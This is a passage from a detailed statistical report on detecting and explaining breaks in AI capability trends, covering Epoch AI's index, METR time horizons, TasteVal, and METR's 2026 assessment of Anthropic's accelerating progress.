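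For this smoothly accelerating series, the estimated break date depends on where the data start and stop. The best split comes in the middle, after year 4, but four more years of the same acceleration would move it to after year 6. With a real break, the estimated date stays the same as new data arrive, apart from some random movement. A forecaster can check whether the date moves by repeating the search with a few early or late years removed.

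It also helps to compare the broken line with smooth curves. For the index, the quadratic has a BIC of 37.5, much worse than the jump model's 15.7. The quadratic accelerates at a constant rate, so it fits poorly when the index rises 6.6 points in the 12 weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. This is evidence only against the quadratic, since an exponential or hyperbolic curve could bend more sharply. The result also depends on GPT-4 again. Without GPT-4, a straight line has a BIC of 15.8, compared with 11.7 for the jump model, so the straight line leaves much less to explain.

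A break and a smooth acceleration are sometimes almost the same thing. If developers adopt a new training method over nine months, the index's growth may speed up quickly but not instantly. Treating this as a break is a useful simplification for a forecast a year or more after the transition, but not for estimating the growth rate during it.

### Monitoring new models

A forecaster who uses a trend every month needs to know soon after it stops working. The simplest method is to check each new record against a prediction interval. If the slope doubled on 9 June 2026, the new trend would reach the upper 90% limit of Epoch AI's published interval in about five months. At that point, a new record would have roughly an even chance of exceeding the limit.

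Checking each model separately wastes information, because several moderately high scores in a row are also evidence of a change. The *CUSUM* method, short for cumulative sum, adds them up. One version for detecting faster progress starts at zero and updates after each release:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − 0.5)

Here z is the forecast error divided by its standard deviation. Subtracting 0.5 stops small errors from accumulating, and the maximum prevents earlier results below the forecast from offsetting a later speed-up. The forecaster raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, often 5.

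Suppose that the slope of the index doubles and new records keep arriving every 53 days, their average interval since September 2024. The scatter around the later line has a standard deviation of about 1.16 points. The gap between actual scores and the old forecast grows by 2.1 points between records, or 1.8 standard deviations. Ignoring noise, this is what happens:

| Record after the change | z | CUSUM |
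|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Second | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Third | 5.3 | 9.2 |

The alarm comes with the third record, after a little over five months. If the old trend were known exactly and the errors were independent and normal, false alarms would occur less than once in 900 records. But the trend is estimated, and its slope has a standard error of 0.6 points a year, which leads to an error of about one standard deviation in forecasts a year ahead. Errors from the slope all go in the same direction, so they accumulate in the sum and cause false alarms. The forecaster should therefore divide each error by the full forecast uncertainty, including the uncertainty in the slope, and periodically refit the line.

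Researchers also use the CUSUM test to look for breaks in existing data. The test adds up the errors from forecasting each point with the points before it. It does not require specifying a break date in advance, but it generally detects breaks less reliably than sup-F tests.

*Bayesian online change detection* assigns a probability to each possible length of the current regime instead of raising an alarm. After each new result, it updates these probabilities according to how well a regime of each length would have predicted that result. It also needs a *hazard rate*, the probability that a new regime begins at any given step.

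Imagine a forecaster who expects a new regime once in 20 records and thinks that its first score would typically differ from the old forecast by about 5 points. The standard deviation within the current regime is again 1.16 points. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a new regime has begun depends on the next score like this:

| Next score above the old trend | Probability of a new regime |
|---|---|
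| 2 standard deviations | 7% |
| 3 standard deviations | 46% |
| 4 standard deviations | 96% |

If the forecaster expects a new regime only once in 50 records, the middle figure falls to 25%. This hazard rate matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, and nobody knows the right rate for AI because researchers have only a few possible breaks to learn from. The calculation also treats extreme scores within a regime as very rare. If they are more common than a normal distribution implies, a single high score should move the probability less. The next model's score then helps to distinguish an outlier from a lasting change, since a new regime should produce more high scores.

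A jump is much easier to detect than a change in slope. When o1-mini came out, it scored 7.4 points above the line through the five earlier records, or nearly five standard errors of the forecast. Three months later, o1 scored 12.9 points above the same line. By the end of 2024, a forecaster monitoring the index on its present scale would have had strong evidence that the old line no longer fit, but would not have known whether the increase was a one-off or the start of faster growth.

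### How soon a test can detect a speed-up

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real break. It rises with the size of the break and the number of observations after the break, and falls with noise. The table gives the power of a test for a bend in June 2026, using the 13 records since September 2024 and the same noise and release interval as before. The test assumes the date of the bend is known and allows a 5% risk of a false alarm.

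| New records | Months since change | Slope rises 50% | Slope doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 11% | 29% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 30% | 81% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 59% | 99% |
| 4 | 7.0 | 83% | over 99% |

A doubling in the speed of progress would probably be detected after about three and a half months, and a 50% speed-up after about seven. Detection takes longer if the date of the break is unknown. With the stricter threshold that a search over dates needs, the power to detect a doubling after two new records falls from 81% to a little under 60%. A search that requires three models on each side of the break would not consider the right date after only two records. These delays are optimistic, because a real forecaster would also have to allow for scores that change when the index is updated.

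For the same reason, failing to find a break soon after a major event is weak evidence that nothing changed. Two months after a 50% speed-up, the test would miss it almost nine times out of ten. A forecaster who reports a statistically insignificant result should also report which changes the test could have detected.

Ho and colleagues tested whether they could detect an acceleration in artificial data. In their example set-up, 600 models come out at random times over ten years, and each is tested on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. Growth in the models' underlying capability speeds up at a chosen date, while the benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. They estimated capabilities from the simulated scores, fitted a hinge to the frontier models and compared the slopes on either side of the estimated bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

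With moderate noise, a twofold speed-up across all models was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the speed-up made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up was detected slightly faster than an eightfold one.

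But the method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

If a real doubling has a 20% chance of occurring during some period and the method would always detect it, a false-alarm rate of 38% means that an alarm raises the probability of a real doubling only to 40%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm would raise it to 83%. The method detects a doubling quickly because it estimates the slope from a few recent models, but it also raises many false alarms because such estimates vary a lot by chance.

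Their rule makes this worse because it uses only the ratio of the slopes, not the uncertainty in that ratio. With the threshold of 2 they used on historical data, a ratio of 2.1 counts as an acceleration even if its plausible range runs from 0.5 to 4, while a precisely estimated ratio of 1.9 does not. If the true ratio is exactly 2, the estimate would exceed the threshold only about half the time, even with a very large sample. Testing whether the slopes differ, with a threshold that allows for the search, would control false alarms better but usually take longer.

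The simulations may also make detection look too easy. Ho and colleagues say they added noise to the data, but their printed formula for capability includes random noise only before the acceleration. If their code follows the formula, models after the break lie exactly on the new line until benchmark scoring adds its own errors. The simulated frontier also lacks some problems of the real one, such as several releases from one company using the same new method.

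The assumed number of models is realistic. Ho and colleagues varied it from 40 to 120 a year, and Epoch AI's September 2026 table contains about 60 models from 2025. But only seven of those set a new overall record. To detect a speed-up sooner, a forecaster could also use the other models, by fitting a separate trend for each developer and testing whether the trends all change slope at about the same time. This would help detect a speed-up caused by a new method that spreads quickly through the industry, but would help less with a breakthrough that one company keeps to itself.

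## What tests on public AI performance data have found

Most published tests use either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon, and most find that progress sped up in 2024. Their results differ on the month, the size of the speed-up and whether scores also jumped. Much of the difference comes from choices that analysts made before fitting anything, such as which release date to assign to a model.

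### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's first test used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It fitted a hinge (two straight lines joined at a bend) to the 17 records, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. To get uncertainty intervals, it repeatedly resampled the models, picked out the record-setters in each sample and refitted the hinge.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
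|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The hinge has a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a straight line, which gives odds of between five and six to one in favor of the hinge. It also had the lower BIC in about 80% of resampled datasets. This is only moderate evidence, because the straight line already explains about 94% of the variation in the record scores and the hinge explains 97%.

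Epoch AI acknowledges that it did not compare the hinge with a smooth exponential. This first analysis didn't allow for a jump either. Because Epoch AI published the scores, anyone can fit the missing alternatives to the same 17 records:

| Model | Date of break | Points per year before | Points per year after | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | none | 10.9 | 10.9 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic curve | none | rising steadily | rising steadily | 48.6 |
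| Hinge | April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 47.0 |
| Jump just before o1-mini | September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 49.1 |
| Jump at the best date | between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 14.6 | 16.0 | 41.9 |

The quadratic model comes within 1.6 of the hinge model, so these scores barely distinguish a bend from a gradual acceleration. The best jump model instead implies that progress was almost as fast in 2022 as in 2025, but stalled for about a year after GPT-4. By the time Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024, the frontier was 14 points below the earlier trend line.

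The early scores are too uncertain to establish that history. The interval for the score of Gopher, the first model in the series, runs from 82 to 110, and GPT-4 was the only model to set a record between March 2022 and February 2024. But the comparison shows that the speed-up in this dataset depends heavily on requiring the two lines to meet.

One of the 17 records may also have the wrong date. The data list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, but Epoch AI's September 2026 table gives the May version 127.2 and a September version 132.7. The 132.3 score probably reflects results from the September version. If that record is removed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets a record in June and the best-fitting bend moves from early April to mid-May, so the error would not change much.

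Ho and colleagues ran the detection method described in the previous section on real data and also found a bend in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their scale, or from about 8 to 16 points a year on Epoch AI's index. This is a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. The index uses Ho and colleagues' method and much of the same benchmark data, so their result does not independently confirm Epoch AI's.

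### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested more alternatives on four measures:

- the index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from several benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smoothly accelerating curves. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

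On the first three measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

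These conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is reassuring because a frontier series alone can exaggerate lucky scores.

The backtest still benefited from hindsight. On the index, it begins with data up to June 2024, before any reasoning models had come out, so nobody could have fitted a separate line to them then. The backtest fits each curve without later scores, but Epoch AI chose the candidate curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. The success of the separate lines shows that they describe the change well, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted it.

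The September 2026 update, which gave the slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, excluded models released before 2023. Epoch AI sorted the rest into reasoning and non-reasoning models instead of splitting them by date. The non-reasoning line therefore has ten records and continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five months after the first reasoning models. On o1-mini's release date, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line.

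GPT-4 has a large influence here too. The frontier rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but the nine non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus onwards rose by 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models improved about 30% faster than that, whereas the published slopes imply that they improved more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models. A forecaster can be more confident that reasoning models moved to a higher and somewhat steeper line than that the rate of progress doubled.

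### Time horizons

METR reports doubling times for three periods, each ending with the latest models it had measured by January 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Models released | Original task suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

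The first figure in the right-hand column combines new estimates with old ones for models from before 2023. METR gives no interval for the period since 2024, which has the fewest models.

Moving the start date from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by about a third on both suites. So the new tasks did not create the speed-up, though they made progress look faster overall. The two suites share most of their tasks, so both could have the same flaw, such as the narrow spread of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

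METR's doubling times do not establish the date of a break either, because steadily accelerating growth would also give a shorter doubling time for a later start date. Less than a year earlier, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had found only weak evidence of any change. Growth in 2023–2025, measured without the shortest tasks, was within 11% of the main trend's rate for 2019–2025, though METR noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

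In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) interpreted the same data as evidence of a slowdown. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models, the last of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth, measured in minutes, had already begun to slow.

A curve of this kind is steepest at half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues' curve was steepest in June 2025, when the horizon was about 100 minutes, so its ceiling would be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in their data and reached 289 minutes on the original suite. The curve failed so quickly partly because they minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives the few longest horizons most of the influence. They also had so few models that they judged the fit on the same data they had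 used to make it.

Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies one S-shaped curve for base models by another for reasoning. The base curve is steepest in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026, which leaves room for much more growth. They also proved that the product of several such curves, each taking off after the last, can look roughly exponential until the final one levels off. A straight line on METR's logarithmic plot could therefore be the result of a series of separate breakthroughs, and it would end if the next one didn't come. They offered the model to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast itself, and their argument supports that more limited claim.

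### A five-month disagreement over release dates

An independent analyst fitted a hinge to the record-setting models in METR's data and placed the bend in February or March 2024. The hinge had a better BIC than a straight line. The analyst then removed a random fifth of the models, refitted both curves and repeated this a few thousand times. The bend dates from these refits were distributed as follows:

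| Percentile | Date of bend |
|---|---|
| 5th | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | late February 2024 |
| 50th | late April 2024 |
| 75th | early May 2024 |
| 95th | mid-May 2024 |

Any two of these samples share most of their models, so the spread of the distribution, which looks narrow at the top, understates the real uncertainty. Roughly doubling the spread would correct for this if the estimate were well behaved, but a bend date isn't, because it tends to fall on the release date of a particular model. Here, the upper percentiles cluster at 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

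Epoch AI also fitted a hinge to METR's data in its first analysis, but found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, after the first reasoning models. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Epoch AI's table gives different dates for three early models:

| Model | Date in Epoch AI's table | Date in METR's data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | February 2019 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2023 | March 2022 |
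| GPT-4o | November 2024 | May 2024 |

With Epoch AI's dates, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o come after better models, so neither sets a record. A hinge fitted to the remaining records bends in early October 2024, and the doubling time falls from about 200 days to 140. With METR's dates and the same horizon values, both models set records. The best-fitting bend moves to 13 May 2024, and the doubling time falls from about 225 days to 135.

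Changing three dates moves the estimated break by almost five months, from after the first reasoning models to before them. Even with METR's dates, moving the break to 12 September 2024 raises the BIC by only 1.9. The data support a speed-up in 2024 much more strongly than any particular month for it.

### Why a hinge can date a jump too early

With METR's dates, hinge fits put the break between February and May 2024 on both measures, before the first reasoning models came out that September. These estimates don't rule out those models as the start of the speed-up, because a hinge dates a jump too early, as the previous section explained. A small invented series shows how large this error can be.

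Suppose that a score rises by 1 point a quarter for six quarters and by 3 points a quarter for the next six, with a jump of 4 points halfway between quarters 6 and 7:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27

The true break is at 6.5. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one at 4.5. In general, the lines meet earlier than the true break by

size of the jump / difference between the slopes

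which is 4/2, or 2 quarters. A least-squares hinge does not bend quite that early, because it also has to pass near the scores for quarters 5 and 6. The table shows the best hinge for this series and for three others that differ only in the size of the jump:

| Jump | Where the true lines meet | Bend in the best hinge | Later slope of the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
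| 4 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

These series contain no noise, so more accurate scores would not correct the date. A larger jump moves the hinge's bend earlier and makes its later slope too steep, so someone extending the later line would overestimate future scores. A drop in level at the break would move the estimated date later.

For the index, Epoch AI's September 2026 lines are 4.7 points apart at o1-mini's release, and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year. The lines therefore meet about seven months before the release, in early February 2024. If the index jumped in September 2024, we would expect a hinge to bend between February and September of that year. Epoch AI's estimate of 8 April falls in that range, so it isn't evidence that the speed-up began before reasoning models.

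The acceleration may not have begun with reasoning models. Among non-reasoning frontier models, there was almost no progress in the year after GPT-4, then growth of 10.8 points a year from early 2024. However, this change in pace depends on a single uncertain score for GPT-4. The index could reflect both a recovery from a slow 2023 and a jump in September 2024.

Time horizons show less evidence of a jump. With METR's dates, allowing a gap between the lines at the best-fitting date reduces the residual sum of squares by only 3% and worsens the BIC by 2.3. The requirement that the lines meet therefore can't explain why the hinge bends in May. The simpler explanation is that the data are insufficient to distinguish May from September.

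Epoch AI once used an even stricter procedure, which fitted the two segments separately and then shifted the second to meet the first. After a reader pointed out that this made the fit worse than necessary, Epoch AI fitted both segments together. The best break date for the index moved by only one day, because the new procedure still required the lines to meet.

### A break in research skill in December 2025

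*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows a later break, but only on one of its two measures. It tests how well models design and interpret machine-learning experiments. The benchmark has eight tasks, in which the model proposes experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them within a limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. Human experts worked on the same tasks with the same agent, and the best human attempt on each task is the baseline.

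The *compute multiplier* compares how much processor time a model and the baseline need to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much has a multiplier of 2. The *performance multiplier* compares final scores and ignores how long each side took to reach them. Jaffe and Sherburn searched both measures for a break, using 17 frontier models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5:

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
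|---|---|---|
| Best date for a break | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Chance of so large an F without a break | less than 0.1% | 12% |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months, then 3.0 | 14.6 months throughout |

They estimated the chances by simulating 3,000 series with no break. The simulation mattered for the performance multiplier, because its F of 7.2 exceeds the published large-sample threshold of about 5.9 from the previous section. Anyone who relied on that threshold would have reported a break in both measures.

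The break in the compute multiplier still appears in most of the checks. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months, including uncertainty about the break's date. In resamples of the tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2's release on 11 December 48% of the time and at GPT-5.4 another 20%. Fitting two lines that meet at the break, instead of separate lines, changed the typical doubling time only from 2.7 months to 2.5. The estimate of the earlier trend is much weaker because it is based on six models over almost two and a half years.

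The same runs show a dramatic acceleration on one measure and none on the other, possibly because scores usually improve more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose the human baseline gets 90% of its final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the rest. A model that scores slightly higher at every stage might match the human's final score in half the time. Its compute multiplier would double while its performance multiplier barely moved. Steady gains in final scores could then look like an acceleration once models approached the human baseline.

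The compute multiplier may still be the right measure for forecasting research costs, because processor time is expensive. But the result supports the claim that the compute needed to match experts is falling faster, not that research quality in general is improving faster.

The previous section's search found no significant break in the index in late 2025 to match this one. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the index instead of time, they again found a break at GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before the break and every 4.6 points after it. Experimental skill therefore seems to have improved faster than general capability. The break is also close in time to the one Anthropic reports for October 2025, which the next section considers.

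### Agreement across measures and domains

The most consistent finding is that the frontier advanced faster from 2024 on the general index, in time horizons and on Epoch AI's mathematics index. These three results are not independent, because the same companies' models appear in all of them and FrontierMath contributes to both the mathematics index and the general one. The speed-up ranges from 40% in Epoch AI's hinge for time horizons to more than a doubling in its September 2026 lines.

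Epoch AI warns that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can use reinforcement learning most easily. The finding may not extend to tasks without automatic checks.

Results on WeirdML V2 suggest that progress does not always speed up, even in programming. But the benchmark has little data from before reasoning models, and its backtests begin only in January 2025.

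Time horizons have also grown more slowly for models that must answer without a chain of thought, meaning without first writing out intermediate steps. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated that these horizons doubled about once a year. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across subject areas, though several areas had too few benchmarks for a reliable comparison. An exponential curve fit the data better than a hyperbolic one, which would have implied ever-shorter doubling times.

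The tasks in *Think Fast* differ from METR's, so the gap between the two doubling times doesn't measure how much reasoning contributes. The gap does show that a forecaster cannot apply the faster trend to every use of AI. TasteVal has a similar limitation, because its designers chose tasks with quick, reliable scoring. When they withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the compute multipliers of the two models tested each fell by about half. These similar drops give no sign that progress is slower on less clearly defined tasks, but two models are too few to estimate a trend.

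## Working out what caused a break

A forecaster who knows when a trend broke can list possible causes. In AI the list is usually long because the likely causes lead to one another. A better model brings in revenue, and that revenue pays for chips to train the next model. Chip supply grew about sixfold in 2023, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Either could have steepened the trend in 2024, and so could changes that developers didn't disclose. A statistical test can't show which of these was responsible, because it uses only scores and dates.

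The forecast depends on what caused the break. The trend will fall back to its old slope if the cause runs out, but will steepen further if the cause keeps growing.

### Evidence that separates causes

If a factor caused a break, more of that factor should usually produce a larger effect. Developers adopted reasoning training at different times and on different scales, so if it sped up progress, the speedup should have come first at the developers that adopted it early and been largest at those that used it most. An evaluator can also test for this relationship within a single model by running it with several limits on how long it may reason and measuring how much each doubling of the limit adds to its score.

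A comparison group helps to remove the effect of causes that all groups share. Suppose that progress in mathematics speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year at some date, while progress in essay writing speeds up from 6 to 8. Shared causes can account for 2 points of the change in mathematics, which leaves 6 for something specific to mathematics. This subtraction assumes that, without the specific cause, both would have sped up by the same amount, and that this cause did not affect essay writing. The second assumption often fails in AI because methods spread. For example, a developer can train an ordinary model on text written by a reasoning model.

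Data on inputs can rule out some causes. In the first section's formula, yearly progress is proportional to log g + log k, where g and k are the factors by which compute and algorithmic efficiency grow each year. If g = 4 and k = 2.5, compute would have to grow 40-fold a year to double the rate of progress on its own. Anyone with access to the developer's compute records can check whether it did.

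A proposed explanation for a break should predict something besides the break itself, such as which tasks will improve most or when the speed-up will end.

### Candidates for the 2024 speed-up

Reasoning training is the proposed cause with the most evidence. The best-fitting split in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes just before o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the series, and models without this training provide a comparison group. In Epoch AI's table, the best non-reasoning score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 132.7 in late September and 135.8 in February 2025, still below the 136.6 that o1-mini had reached five months earlier. An improvement that helped all models equally should have made the non-reasoning records rise faster too, but they slowed from 11.5 points a year across the four records up to June 2024, excluding GPT-4, to about 8 across the next four.

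Comparing the progress of reasoning models with that of other models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Once reasoning models worked, companies had good reason to move their best researchers and most of their chips to them, which would have slowed progress on the other models.

The pattern across companies also fits the explanation that reasoning models caused the 2024 speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the index down by developer and finds that the speed-up was specific to OpenAI, which had released the first reasoning models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year.

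The pattern across tasks can also help identify the cause of a break. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so its effects should be largest on such tasks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe striking gains on tasks of this kind during 2025. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25%, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. But we lack equally good measures for tasks that computers can't check, so it is hard to say how much less AI improved on those.

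Longer inference, meaning more computation each time the model answers, arrived with reasoning training, and their effects are hard to separate because the training teaches models to use the extra time. The *Think Fast* study found that time horizons without written reasoning doubled only about once a year, which suggests that inference matters. *METR Time Horizons* considers Toby Ord's argument that longer inference drove most of the recent gains. If he is right, progress should soon return to its pre-2024 rate, because users pay for inference every time they run a model and developers can't keep lengthening it much faster than it gets cheaper.

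There is less evidence that spending caused the break. Epoch AI describes the compute used to train frontier language models with a single growth rate since 2020, so training compute shows no matching break. Bengio and colleagues also say that the gains from reasoning came largely without larger training runs. The chip surge of 2023 could still have helped indirectly, by giving researchers more chips for the experiments that led to reasoning models.

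Cleaner training data is the hardest explanation to assess because developers rarely publish what they train on, so forecasters can't tell how much the data improved or when. Better data should also help non-reasoning models, but their progress did not speed up in September 2024. It could have contributed to their recovery earlier that year, after the slow months that followed GPT-4.

Reasoning training, along with the longer inference it makes useful, is therefore the best explanation for the jump in September 2024. It cannot explain faster progress that spring, if that was real, because no reasoning model had come out yet.

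### Why reinforcement learning might give only a temporary speed-up

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. It argued that developers could at first scale this training much faster than their budgets grew because they had been spending so little on it.

Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, while the compute used for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows 16-fold a year. Suppose also that each fourfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 5 points to the company's score, and that other training adds nothing.

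| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Share | Points gained that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 400 | 16 | 4% | 10 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 256 | 16% | 10 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 4,096 | 64% | 10 |
| 4 | 25,600 | at most 25,600 | at most 100% | at most 6.6 |
| 5 | 102,400 | at most 102,400 | at most 100% | 5, if the share was already 100% |

For three years, the company improves twice as fast as its budget alone would allow. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the budget, and the yearly gain falls back to 5 points. The company keeps its lead of almost 17 points, or about three years of ordinary progress. A forecaster who tested the series in year 3 would find a slope change, but over ten years the same break would look more like a level shift spread over several years.

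If models' time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. That advantage would remain after growth slowed.

The mechanism is plausible, but the date of the slowdown depends on reinforcement learning's initial share and how quickly it grew, and companies keep both figures secret. A developer could also delay the slowdown by finding better reinforcement learning methods. The public index showed no sign of a slowdown up to June 2026, but this is only weak evidence against a recent one. A 50% rise in the slope takes about seven months to detect, and a halving should take about as long because it changes the slope by the same amount.

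### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much better data on inputs than any outside analysis of the 2024 speed-up. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, as well as benchmark results for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for future ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

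Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he said Anthropic withheld what drives the speed-up because the information is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

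The redactions therefore make the cause harder for outsiders to check than the rate of progress. Outsiders can at least compare the estimated rate with scores for public models, but they have no similar check on how much of the progress comes from AI assistance.

### The break in Anthropic's own index

METR measured the rate of Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

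METR's overall judgement is less precise. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They had expected diminishing returns to make a large speed-up difficult, so the internal evidence shifted their view.

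The recent data include three unreleased systems that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. These systems may add less information than three separate models would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them. He takes them to be different versions of the same pre-trained models as the public ones. If so, their errors are probably related to those of the public models.

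The choice of October 2025 as the dividing date also affects the result. That month is a year before the one METR assessed, and nostalgebraist sees a break in Anthropic's public scores at about the same time. But if analysts choose a date because the curve seems to bend there, the usual confidence interval will be too narrow (see the section on testing for breaks). According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices. The bottom of that range is well below the bottom of the confidence interval, so the interval can't reflect all the uncertainty from those choices.

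An earlier episode shows how much the choice of break date can matter. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. Growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, when the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. There is so little data after that break that a single strong model determines the slope.

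### One jump or a faster rate

A more specific objection to the 1.9 figure is that it may reflect a single step at Mythos. Public models alone could support that reading, but Mowshowitz rejects it because of the unreleased models.

A rough calculation shows how much of the speed-up the step could explain. In dprkay's redrawing of METR's graph, the later trend rises 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have risen about 15. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read off Anthropic's graph. The earlier trend would have added 2 to 3 points in the two months between the models, which leaves a step of about 5.4 points.

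The jump falls about halfway through the year since October 2025. By the formula in the second section, it would make a separate line fitted to that year about 8 points a year too steep. A line that has to meet the earlier one in October would be about 6 points a year too steep. So even if the underlying rate had stayed at 15 points a year, a forecaster would have found an apparent speed-up by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. The jump would have to be about 9 to 12 points to produce the whole factor of 1.9.

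The step at Mythos could account for roughly half of the measured speed-up, but probably not all of it. dprkay reached a similar view by refitting the data without the smaller Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the remaining points quite well. That fit uses even fewer models than METR's, so the exact figure is unreliable.

If the break was a single jump and the rate is still 15 points a year, Anthropic's index will be about 14 points lower in a year than METR's trend line implies.

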